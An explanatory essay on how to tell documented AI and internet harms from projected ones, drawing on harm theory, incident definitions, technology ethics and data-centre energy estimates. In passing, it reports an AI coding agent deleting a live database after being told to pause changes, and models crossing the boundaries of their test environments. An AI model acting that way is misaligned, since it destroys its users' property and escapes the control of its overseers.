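# Concrete and speculative harms of the internet and artificial intelligence

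## What makes a harm concrete or speculative

Harms of the internet and artificial intelligence (AI) range from events that have already happened to specific victims, such as a company paying a fraudster who cloned its director's voice, to outcomes that nobody has seen, such as human extinction caused by AI systems that nobody controls. Commentators usually call the fraud "concrete" and extinction "speculative". The label matters because people who call a harm speculative are often arguing that attention, research money or legislation should go to something else.

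Large expert reviews sort AI risks along similar lines. Drawing on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that some risks already have documented harms, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors come largely from Chinese companies and institutes, describes criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as risks that have already turned into tangible harm to a considerable extent. It describes catastrophe as a risk whose triggers nobody yet understands well.

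"Documented" and "projected" are more neutral terms than "concrete" and "speculative". A documented harm has occurred, and a stated kind of evidence supports its link to the technology. A projected harm has not occurred, or not on the scale claimed, but people infer it from a model, a test, a trend or an argument. Many disputed cases fit neither description because the injury is real but nobody has shown that the technology caused it. "Concrete" is most misleading in these cases, and explaining why requires a definition of harm.

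### Harm as a comparison

A harm is a setback to the interests of a person, group, organisation or environment, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Philosophers call the idea behind this comparison the counterfactual comparative account. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states that an event *e* is overall harmful for a subject *S* if and only if *S* is better off in the closest possible world where *e* does not occur than *S* is as a result of *e*. The "closest possible world" is the situation that differs from the actual one only as much as leaving out *e* requires. When the event is the arrival or use of a technology, that situation is the counterfactual baseline.

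The size of a harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If an accountant transfers £200,000 after a call in the director's cloned voice, the harm is £200,000, because the money would still be in the account without the call. Comparing victims with their own past would often give a different answer. A teenager with a phone may be gloomier at fifteen than at twelve but would have been so without one, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole change to the phone.

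The account has well-known problems with some simple cases. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates them with two examples about golf clubs. In the first, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of clubs. Bob would have been better off with them, so her decision counts as a harm under the account, which hardly anyone accepts. In the second, Alice steals Bob's clubs, which he would have lost that day anyway. He ends up no worse off than he would have been, so the theft does not count as harming him, and hardly anyone accepts that either. Philosophers call this second kind of case preemption.

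Preemption comes up with technology all the time. If the fraudster had a gifted human mimic ready to make the same call, the victim has still plainly lost £200,000 to a fraud, but the cloning software has added nothing to the loss. Whether the *fraud* did harm and whether the *software* did are separate questions with separate baselines. (Researchers call the danger that a technology adds to existing tools its marginal risk.)

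*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a repair in two parts. The first handles preemption by letting the analyst hold some facts as they actually were while imagining that the event did not happen. If Alice had not stolen the clubs, and nobody else had taken them either, Bob would still have them, so her theft caused the loss. The second part avoids the verdict that Alice harms Bob by not giving him her clubs. It compares the outcome with a default, a level of wellbeing that the person could properly expect. Roughly, an event does harm when it causes the outcome to fall below that default. Bob has no claim on Alice's generosity, so his default is a life without the clubs. If she had promised them to him, his default would include them, and she would harm him by keeping them.

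Beckers et al. give the example of a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, while its human driver needs ten to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures the driver much less than the collision would have. If an unhurt driver scores 1, the fence injury 0.6 and the collision 0.2 (the numbers are only for illustration), the car harmed him relative to a default of 1 but not relative to a default of 0.2. Beckers et al. also describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do on the whole but misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may agree on every fact about the scan, but the family compares the death with what would have happened with a human reader, who would probably have caught the tumour, while the hospital compares it with what could happen under the policy of using the system,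 which it defends as the best one available.

Beckers and colleagues regard this room for disagreement about the default as a strength of their definition. That seems right, but it has a drawback. Measurement can show how far an outcome lies from a baseline, but data alone cannot settle which baseline to use, because that choice is partly moral.

Some philosophers would abandon the concept of harm. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and his co-authors quote, calls it a "Frankensteinian jumble" that better-defined notions should replace. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary harms, not just the odd cases, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that the victim would not have been. This is a serious objection to a theory of what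 harm is, but less serious for using the comparison to measure harm. A study that compares the average of a thousand people with an app and a thousand without it does not depend on there being a fact about how any one of them would have fared.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Saying that something can cause harm is different from saying that it has or probably will. For example, IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. Its categories grade the strength of the evidence that an agent is a hazard, not how likely anyone is to get cancer from it (IARC, 2018).

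Safety engineers consider the severity of a harm as well as its probability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which sets out vocabulary for AI developers, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Voice-cloning software, for example, is a hazard. The risk is the chance that somebody will use it against a particular company this year, combined with the sum the company could lose, and the harm is the money it actually loses.

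AI researchers use these words less consistently. The same paper uses the example of goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an objective that only approximates what they want. Safety researchers generally treat it as a hazard, but that could mean a hazard in any system, including today's ordinary software, or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming against its makers, which may never exist.

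### Two attempts at standard definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets many shared economic definitions, has tried to fix the terms for AI. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks and legal instruments. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

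- injury or harm to people's health, psychological harm included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that *could plausibly* lead to one of the same results. Near misses and AI-related risks in general count as hazards. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD (2025) has since added a common framework for reporting incidents, with 29 criteria.

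The OECD clearly separates incidents from hazards by whether harm has materialised, but it doesn't specify how probable harm must be for an event to "plausibly" lead to it. A delivery robot that nearly hits a cyclist is a hazard. A chain of events that might end in human extinction is also a hazard if one finds it plausible, and the dispute is about whether it is. "Hazard" also has different meanings across fields, since the IARC uses it for an agent and the OECD for an event or circumstance.

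*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists four elements that an AI harm must have: (1) an entity that (2) experienced a harm event or harm issue that (3) can be directly linked to (4) the behaviour of an AI system. The list drew on about 100 entries that CSET researchers had annotated in a public database of AI incidents. The entity may be a person, a group, a company, a place or the natural environment. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but had a reasonable probability of occurring.

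Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near-miss, which is a harm issue with imminent danger. If the crossing is empty, the fault is still a harm issue, because someone may be crossing next time.

The direct link is the strictest of the four elements. It requires that the harm would not have occurred if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, though the AI need not be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase exclude a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless, AI-powered metro train hit a wall, because staff had failed to deploy the train's brakes after a maintenance check. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model struggled to classify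 jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her late. They exclude a long-used formula for estimating kidney function that understated the risk to African-American patients and likely affected the care of tens of thousands of people. That harm was real and directly linked to the formula, but the formula was not AI.

"Absent or behaved differently" covers two baselines, which can lead to different conclusions. The patient would have lived if the brain-scan system had behaved differently. If the hospital had never installed the system, this patient would probably also have lived, but others would probably have died without its better accuracy.

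Hoffmann and Frase also divide harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. Nobody can directly observe intangible harm, though its effects may show. When a child watches a violent video, an onlooker may see the child cry, but the child could be harmed without crying. One event can cause both kinds of harm. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The accusations put households into debt, which is a tangible harm, and fell disproportionately on immigrants, which is an intangible one.

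The CSET annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their cases, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the match, and it was unclear whether this had harmed the fans or only annoyed them. When the team adapted its framework to the incident database, it stopped separating events from issues for intangible harms because the distinction was too blurred and the reports had too little detail. Whether an intangible harm has happened may have no clear answer even when all the facts are known.

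### Three questions in one word

People tend to combine three questions when they call a harm "concrete": whether it has happened, whether anyone can observe it, and whether its cause is established. Perset and Aranda list materialisation and tangibility as separate dimensions of harm, along with quantifiability and timeframe. Attribution is a further question, which requires showing that the technology and not something else caused the harm. Four cases show how the answers to these questions can differ.

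| Case | Has it happened? | Can anyone observe it? | Is the cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost to a voice-cloning fraud | Yes | Yes, in bank records | Mostly; an ordinary impostor might have succeeded too |
| A hiring tool that marks women down | Yes, once an employer uses it on applicants | Seldom in one rejection; more easily across many | Often for the group, rarely for one applicant |
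| A teenager's depression blamed on an app | The depression, yes | Partly, through symptoms and diagnosis | Disputed |
| Human extinction caused by AI | No | It would be as tangible as harm gets | There is no event to explain yet |

Only the fraud comes close to a yes in every column. The rejected applicant has a letter of refusal, but she can't tell from it whether she lost the job because of bias or because another candidate was stronger. An investigator can show that the tool discriminates by changing the sex on otherwise identical applications and seeing the scores change, but this doesn't show whether she would have got the job without the bias.

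Depression and extinction, the two rows people most often contrast, can be called speculative for different reasons. A parent who calls the depression concrete means that it has happened, and a sceptic who calls it speculative means that nobody has shown that the app caused it, so they can both be right. Extinction is a tangible harm by type, but it is a harm issue in CSET's sense only if one accepts that it has a "reasonable probability".

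A fall in employment can be measured precisely even when its cause is uncertain. The World Internet Conference cites research by the Bank of Korea, which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Some 268,000 of those jobs were in industries with high exposure to AI, where employment among people in their fifties rose. Administrative records count the fall closely, but the bank's researchers could not isolate AI's contribution from other influences, such as changes in hiring. The 268,000 figure is therefore a measure of the fall in those industries, not of how many jobs were lost because of AI.

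A whole category of risk can also include both concrete and speculative harms. The conference's writing on catastrophic risk includes cases in which advanced models crossed the intended boundaries of test environments and affected real systems. Those events happened, but getting from them to a catastrophe still requires an inference, and anyone arguing about it should separate what has been recorded from what is projected.

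### What "speculative" can mean

People also use "speculative" loosely. They apply it to harms that are unproven, improbable, distant or merely unquantified, and these properties are largely unrelated.

An unproven harm is one that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out, such as the app's part in a particular depression. It may still be quite likely. An improbable harm may have excellent evidence behind it. For example, the chance that a self-driving car will kill a given pedestrian tomorrow is tiny, but the Arizona crash leaves no doubt that such cars can kill. IARC's separation of evidence from likelihood is useful because weak evidence for a danger is easy to mistake for evidence that the danger is small. A harm can also be distant in time without being doubtful. Nobody doubts that the servers companies install this year will be scrap some years from now.

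Even harms that are widely considered concrete can be poorly quantified. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited.

The meanings of "speculative" also support different conclusions. Improbability is a reason to discount a harm, though a severe enough outcome can outweigh a low probability. Distance in time affects when to act. Lack of proof is mainly a reason to investigate, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Critics who call extinction from AI speculative are justified if they mean that it is unproven. If they mean that it is improbable, they need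 to argue for a low probability, just as those who warn of it need to argue for a high one.

### Infrastructure, platforms and AI systems

Blaming "the internet" or "AI" for a harm does not identify which layer of technology caused it, and different companies own different layers. The bottom layer is internet infrastructure, which includes the cables, masts, exchanges, servers and data centres that carry and store traffic. Platforms such as social networks, marketplaces and messaging services run on top of it. AI systems form a third layer and may stand alone or be part of a platform. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, the program that turns inputs into predictions or content, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface.

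The voice-cloning fraud involved every layer. An AI system produced the voice, a messaging or telephone service delivered it, and cables and masts carried the signal, as they do for legitimate calls. Removing any of them would have stopped this particular fraud, so the but-for test alone can't identify which layer was responsible. We must also judge which layer made the difference compared with the fraud's usual methods, and who could have prevented it without an unreasonable burden. In the depression case, the platform's design is usually blamed, but an AI system may choose what the teenager sees next, so a complaint about "the algorithm" concerns both the design and the AI system.

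Some hazards arise from how the layers depend on each other. The World Internet Conference cites a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that a small number of suppliers provide most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. If banks rely on these suppliers for core activities, an outage at one of them could disrupt many banks at once, even if no model gives a wrong answer.

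A failure in one layer can also be repaired in another. In July 2025 an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause code changes. The agent's behaviour caused the damage, but the platform's urgent response included separating development databases from live ones to limit the damage from a similar mistake.

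## Can a technology be harmful in itself?

The coding platform removed much of the danger by separating development databases from live ones, and it did not have to give up its AI agent. Calling a technology harmful in itself means claiming that no such fix will work, and that the only way to avoid the harm is to do without the technology. Philosophers were debating such claims long before the internet, usually with guns, bridges and power stations as examples.

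### The neutrality thesis

According to the neutrality thesis, only what people do with a technology can be morally good or bad, not the technology itself. The same kitchen knife can cut bread or a throat. The popular version is the US National Rifle Association's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the slogan with the view that technologies affect people's values and way of life, so that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

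Few philosophers defend the thesis explicitly. Heyndels (2023) names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception, and Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call his defence the best one even though they reject it. Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, argues that values are things people hold and act on. An artefact can do neither, so it has no values. Pitt challenges opponents who say that the designer's values end up in the artefact to show where they are. A drawing of a bridge shows spans and clearances, but not prejudice. On this view, blame for any harm falls on people, usually those who used the artefact.

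Critics usually start from designers' purposes, as Heyndels describes. On this view, the thumbscrew is not neutral because somebody designed it to cause pain. Pitt can accept that the purpose was cruel and still attribute the cruelty to the designer. The critic's best answer is probably that "two iron bars and a screw" does not yet describe a thumbscrew, because we can't say what an artefact is without saying what it is for.

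Another reply to the neutrality thesis is based on a technology's effects rather than its purposes. The IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, argues that guns make it much more likely that people will be killed in a particular way, whoever pulls the trigger. It also notes that the neutrality thesis comforts inventors and engineers by seeming to absolve them of responsibility.

The philosopher David Morrow found a better argument, and Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess his debate with Pitt. Morrow took the thesis to mean that a technology does harm on balance only if its users want something bad, so he looked for technologies that do such harm although their users want nothing bad. Suppose that every boat in a fishery buys a net that catches twice as much. Each crew wants only to make a living, and each does better with the new net whatever the others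 do, but together they deplete the fishery. All of them would have been better off if nobody had invented the net.

Pitt could accept this too, because his thesis is that artefacts carry no values, and his argument is about who deserves the blame. Asbestos has no values, but its fibres damage the lungs of builders who only wanted to keep a house warm. So even if Pitt is right, some artefacts may be harmful in themselves.

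### Winner's two claims

The best-known text on the other side is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980). It makes two claims that need different evidence.

Langdon Winner's first claim is that the design of a device can settle a dispute in a community. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick, who owned a reaper factory in Chicago, was fighting the union of his skilled iron moulders when he installed pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years, by which time the union was gone. The purchase makes much more sense as a move against the union than as an investment in efficiency.

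Winner thought such effects could occur without anyone plotting to cause them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms and cost too much for small ones. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. In such cases, Winner wrote, "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance" in favour of certain interests.

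Winner also claimed that some technologies need a certain form of power, whatever their designers intended. He distinguished technologies that strictly require such an arrangement from those that are only strongly compatible with it. The atomic bomb strictly requires hierarchy, because a state that has one must keep it under a centralised chain of command. Advocates of solar power make only the weaker claim that it goes well with local democracy, since either a village or a large company can own the panels. Winner also asked whether the hierarchy needed to run a plant stays inside it or spreads to the society around it.

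Claims that a technology requires a particular political system are easy to overstate. Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, summarises Winner as saying that we cannot decide to have nuclear plants and also preserve democratic social forms. France and Sweden have run reactors for decades and are still democracies. However, a nuclear plant does need armed guards, some secrecy and staff who follow orders, and a country with many plants will have more of all three.

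### The dispute over the bridges

Winner's most famous example, the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, is also his most doubtful. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s onwards, built about 200 of them. Winner wrote that Moses deliberately made them too low for buses, to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who seldom had cars, away from places such as Jones Beach, a seaside park Moses had created.

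Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). Joerges, a sociologist, traced Caro's evidence about the motive to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, reported an instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, remembered stopping on the parkway, buying a yardstick and finding that a bridge was 11 feet high at the kerb, when he had expected 14. He inferred the motive from the height.

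Joerges objected that American parkways barred buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles anyway, so Moses could hardly have let buses in. Visitors could also reach the beaches by ordinary roads. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a bus timetable from summer 1937 that lists several daily services from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. In Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), the French sociologist argues that the low bridges were meant to keep out trucks, and that a designer's intention is always difficult to infer from a design.

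Campanella (2017), in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, measured the bridge clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared 20 original bridges there with 20 on other parkways of the time. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that the Southern State bridges were usually lower by a foot or more. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives an average clearance of 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, on the eastbound side, with four bridges below eight feet.

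The ban on commercial traffic explains why parkway bridges were low, but not why these bridges were lower than the rest. Campanella's figures therefore support Shapiro's account that Moses gave a special order, but they are weaker evidence of whom he wanted to exclude. The Manhattan Institute argues that most of the people such bridges would have shut out in the 1920s and 1930s were working-class whites, and Campanella told Newsday that "classism" describes many American highways more accurately than racism does.

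Winner (2020), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, repeats the story without answering these critics. He also mistakenly places the bridges on the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built beside the parkways to relieve congestion. He adds that, whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire people to look for other political artefacts. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that people will find any.

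The debate has mostly been about Moses's motive, but harm depends on what the bridges changed. While the ban was in force, they had almost no additional effect, because the rules already kept out every bus the bridges would have blocked. (This is preemption again, as with the stolen golf clubs.) But a later official could have lifted the ban with a signature, and buses would still not have fitted under the bridges. The example does support the claim that building a policy into concrete makes it expensive to reverse, whether Moses acted out of racism, snobbery or a dislike of trucks.

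### Affordances and determinism

A bridge that is too low for a bus blocks it completely. Most designs have weaker effects, usually described in terms of "affordances". The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. In debates about technology, it means a feature that makes an outcome easier without forcing it.

Affordances depend on the user as well as the object. Joerges quotes Latour's observation that automatic door closers discriminate against very small children, very old people and anyone carrying packages. A healthy adult with free hands would not notice the difficulty. An essay from Santa Clara University makes a similar point about guns, arguing that having one can incline the owner to act in certain ways, though it does not compel anybody to kill.

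We can reject the view that technology is neutral without denying that users make their own choices. Suppose a messaging service adds a button that forwards a message to 50 people at once. Each person who uses it to forward a false rumour chooses to do so. But if forwarding now takes one second instead of five minutes, more rumours will probably spread, and the company could have predicted that. The user and the company can therefore both be responsible. The company can easily test whether the button has this effect by removing it for half its users and comparing how many rumours each group forwards.

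Critics of Winner often accuse him of technological determinism, the view that the features of a technology fix how people use it and how society develops. The sociologist Steve Woolgar, whom Joerges quotes, complained that people who tell stories like the one about the bridges credit the technology with a single definite effect when other social causes could have produced it. Woolgar was right to raise this problem of attribution, which is a reason to look for better evidence about effects but doesn't justify thinking that there are none.

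Joerges went further, arguing that the power of a bridge or a building lies in the rules about who may use it, and only rarely and in trivial ways in its form. He has a point about ownership, but the claim is too strong. NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high-school students that hit a low bridge on the Southern State Parkway. The bus would have been too tall for the bridge whatever the rules were.

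His point fits software much better than bridges. The company that owns a feed can change how it ranks posts overnight, for every user, at little cost in materials. If the feed keeps doing harm, that is usually because the company has a reason not to change it, such as advertising revenue. Winner's observation that concrete outlasts the decision to pour it applies more to the cables and data centres that software runs on.

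### Four meanings of "harmful in itself"

People who say that a technology is harmful in itself may mean any of four things:

- merely running it does harm, whatever anyone uses it for;
- its design does harm in ordinary use;
- it lends itself to misuse, which means use against the law or against its makers' rules;
- its existence does harm, even to people against whom nobody has used it.

The idea that a technology can do harm just by existing has a long history, though it sounds mystical. Winner recalls that Sparta demanded the removal of the walls connecting Athens to its port at Piraeus. The walls weren't used to attack anyone. The Spartans objected because Athens had less to fear from them once it could sit out a siege, which shifted the balance of power as soon as the walls stood.

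Here is one plausible example of each meaning for four technologies.

| | Merely running it | Design in ordinary use | Misuse | Existing at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre cable | The equipment at each end uses electricity | Very little | Spies tap it | Banks close branches once most customers are online, which hurts those who are not |
| Recommendation feed | Its servers use electricity | Ranking by attention keeps a user up late | Propagandists push a rumour up the ranking with fake accounts | Newspapers write for the feed, and readers who never open it get the same headlines |
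| Face-recognition system | It measures the face of everyone who passes | It makes more false matches for some groups than for others | A police officer looks up a former partner | People avoid a demonstration in case a camera identifies them |
| General-purpose language model | Training and answering use electricity | A user relies on a fluent but false answer | A fraudster writes convincing letters in 20 languages | Teachers stop trusting homework, including honest homework |

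The neutrality thesis is most convincing for harms caused by misuse. The officer who looks up his former partner deserves the blame, and a better officer would not have done it. The thesis is least convincing for the electricity a technology uses, since sending the same file over the same cable uses the same amount whatever the sender's intentions.

Judged by design, the cable is the least harmful because it treats all traffic alike. A village that the cable bypasses has only missed a benefit, like Bob when he isn't given the golf clubs, unless someone had promised it a connection. Some people would still say that the cable's route harmed the village. The village does lose something once the bank in the next town closes because most of its customers have gone online.

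The line between ordinary use and misuse isn't always clear. A government that scans a demonstration to list its critics is using face recognition as the vendor designed it. The harm comes from ordinary use if the country's law and the vendor's terms permit the scan, and from misuse if the law forbids it. So the claim that a technology is harmful only when people misuse it depends partly on who wrote those rules.

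The harm a technology causes by existing depends on how it could be used. Nobody would stay away from a demonstration because of a camera that couldn't identify anyone. Unlike misuse, though, this harm can occur even if the police never switch the camera's identification system on. Someone who stays home for fear of being identified has lost the chance to take part, and the system's logs would not record that loss.

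### Can anyone remove the harm?

A stricter definition would replace these four meanings with a single test: a harm is inherent if nobody can remove it without giving up the technology or what it does. The test resembles Winner's idea of strict requirement, but it applies to any kind of harm. When a harm is removable, designers can be asked to remove it. Costa and Andrade defend an approach to this called Value Sensitive Design, in which designers consider moral values while they are building an artefact. The remaining choices for an inherent harm are to accept it, to restrict who may have the technology or to do without it.

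It is sometimes easy to tell whether a harm is inherent in a technology. Destructiveness is inherent in a bomb, because a device that can't destroy anything isn't a bomb. A cable's energy use is also inherent, because any signal takes energy to send, but the emissions can be avoided because the electricity doesn't have to come from coal. If a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces because its developers trained it mostly on light-skinned ones, better training data should narrow the gap without stopping the system from recognising faces.

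Face recognition also shows why the test has to be applied to a particular function and not to a whole technology. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored template, and the owner has agreed to it. A camera that searches a crowd for a wanted man has to measure everyone in the crowd. The operator can reduce the harm by deleting everybody else's measurements within a second, but the search can't work without taking them. The loss of anonymity is therefore inherent in searching crowds and avoidable in unlocking phones, although both may use much the same software.

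Whether a recommendation feed is harmful in itself depends on how one describes its function. If the function is to show people posts that they will be glad to have seen, the company can add a stopping point at midnight and the feed will work as well as before. If it is to keep people looking at advertisements for as long as possible, any change that sends them to bed earlier makes the feed work less well. A company, or a critic arguing for a ban, could make almost any harm look inherent by describing the product narrowly enough. The fairest description is probably what users would say they came for. On that description, late-night scrolling is a profitable harm that the company could remove without making the feed worse.

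A claim that a harm cannot be removed should also include a date, because someone may later find a fix. Language models sometimes invent facts, and nobody has shown whether developers could eliminate this entirely while keeping the models' ability to answer unfamiliar questions. The harm may be inherent, or developers may not have found the fix yet. When engineers call a harm unavoidable, they sometimes mean that the laws of physics rule out a fix, and sometimes only that this year's budget doesn't cover one.

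The test works worst for general-purpose tools. A cable's function can be described in a sentence, but nobody can list everything that people do with a language model. Suppose that a model can explain how a software flaw works. The explanation helps a company fix the flaw and a thief exploit it. If the model's function is to answer any question, every refusal gives up part of that function, so every misuse counts as inherent. If its function is to be generally useful, the developer can block thousands of requests and still have a generally useful model, so hardly any misuse counts as inherent. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the test can give opposite results for the same model.

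It is more informative to consider each capability separately and ask how much legitimate use would be lost by preventing the harm. If a language model refuses to write threats to a named person, honest users lose almost nothing. If it refuses to explain software flaws, the people who repair them lose a great deal, and the refusal may achieve little if thieves can find the explanation elsewhere. Because this trade-off differs from one capability to the next, the claim that language models are inherently harmful is too broad to be worth much argument for or against.

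Harms of existence raise a different problem for the test, which assumes that giving up the technology would at least end the harm. In the fishing net and homework examples, that may be false for anyone acting alone. A crew that goes back to its old net catches less while the others continue to deplete the fish. If one company withdraws its language model, the teacher still can't trust the homework, because the pupil may have used another company's.

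## The physical costs of networks and data centres

Harm from running the internet and AI, whatever people use them for, should show up in power use, water and air quality. Engineers know how to measure all three, but the best-known figures are estimates from models rather than direct measurements.

### Electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Energy demand from AI* that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the global total. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a figure of 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17%.

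The IEA considers even the current electricity consumption of data centres substantially uncertain. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates US consumption from equipment shipments rather than meter readings. The researchers start with the servers that manufacturers ship, assume how long each one stays in service and how much power it draws, and add storage, network equipment and cooling. They estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their estimates for earlier years are slightly lower than the ones their laboratory published in 2024, mainly because the industry data now show fewer AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024.

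AI's share is harder to estimate. According to the IEA, electricity consumption in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, while consumption in all data centres grew by about 70 TWh. Unless other data centres cut their use, the AI-focused ones therefore used at most 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025, or 43% of the 2025 total for all data centres. Their true share is probably lower, since ordinary computing has also been growing, but it leaves out the AI that runs in ordinary data centres.

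These totals exclude the transmission networks that carry the traffic and the devices at the other end. In 2024, the IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* put the consumption of household computers, phones and televisions at about twice that of data centres. A mast or a router draws much of its power even when traffic is light, so sending one more film adds much less to a network's electricity use than the average per film, which is calculated by dividing the network's yearly electricity use by the data it carries.

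### From one query to a yearly total

Suppose, for illustration, that people send a chatbot 10 billion short questions a day and that a server uses 0.3 watt-hours while working on each one. That makes 3 gigawatt-hours a day, or 1.1 terawatt-hours a year.

The servers also use power while idle. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 servers answering queries will work at 20% of capacity and draw 20% of their maximum power when idle. If a server runs at full power for a fifth of the time and idles for the rest, idling adds 80% to the electricity it uses to answer queries. According to the IEA, cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient large data centre and over 30% in an inefficient one. Training uses additional electricity, and a run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 0.24 TWh.

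| What the count includes | TWh a year |
|---|---|
| Servers while they answer | 1.1 |
| The same, with idle time | 2.0 |
| The same, with cooling | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| The same, with one training run | 2.4 to 3.1 |

Two people could therefore start from the same 0.3 watt-hours and honestly report totals that differ almost threefold.

Making the chips also takes energy, mostly in factories whose consumption data-centre figures leave out. If an operator replaces chips after four years instead of five, the manufacturing energy per year of use rises by a quarter. Yet in the model that Smith and colleagues use, the same change lowers US data-centre electricity use in 2030 from 649 to 590 TWh, because fewer old chips are still running. That reduction excludes the extra manufacturing energy, so it overstates the benefit of early replacement.

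The type of request can affect energy use more than any of these boundaries. The IEA says that generating video, reasoning at length or carrying out many steps unsupervised can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If one question in a hundred took a thousand times as much, the figure in the first line of the table would rise from 1.1 to 12 TWh. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, which is under 1% of what data centres use.

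### How electricity becomes harm

The harm from a kilowatt-hour of electricity depends first on its source. For a new data centre, the relevant sources are the power stations that raise their output to meet the extra demand. A company can buy as much solar power over a year as its servers use and still depend on gas at night.

Power stations that burn fossil fuels emit carbon dioxide, which warms the climate equally wherever it enters the air. The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now. Even the 2035 figure would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

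Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, and the harm they do depends heavily on where the gas is burned. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs of people nearby. Over several hours, nitrogen oxides also help form ozone and fine particles, which the wind carries much further.

Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water, and so do many of the power stations that supply them. Operators can cool their servers without evaporating water, but this usually takes more electricity. Withdrawal is all the water an operator takes from a river or aquifer, while consumption is the part that doesn't go back, and confusing the two can greatly exaggerate the loss. A national total for water use is a poor measure of harm, because water lost in a rainy region deprives hardly anyone, while water lost in a drying river basin may come out of a farmer's share.

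Data centres can raise or lower household power bills. According to the IEA, new demand raises prices where supply is tight, because it requires spending on new power stations and lines. Where a region has spare capacity, a large and steady customer can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. However, data centres are built faster than utilities can expand supply, and their developers often request larger connections than they need at first, which can leave other customers paying for idle equipment. Regulators decide how much of that cost households bear.

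### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

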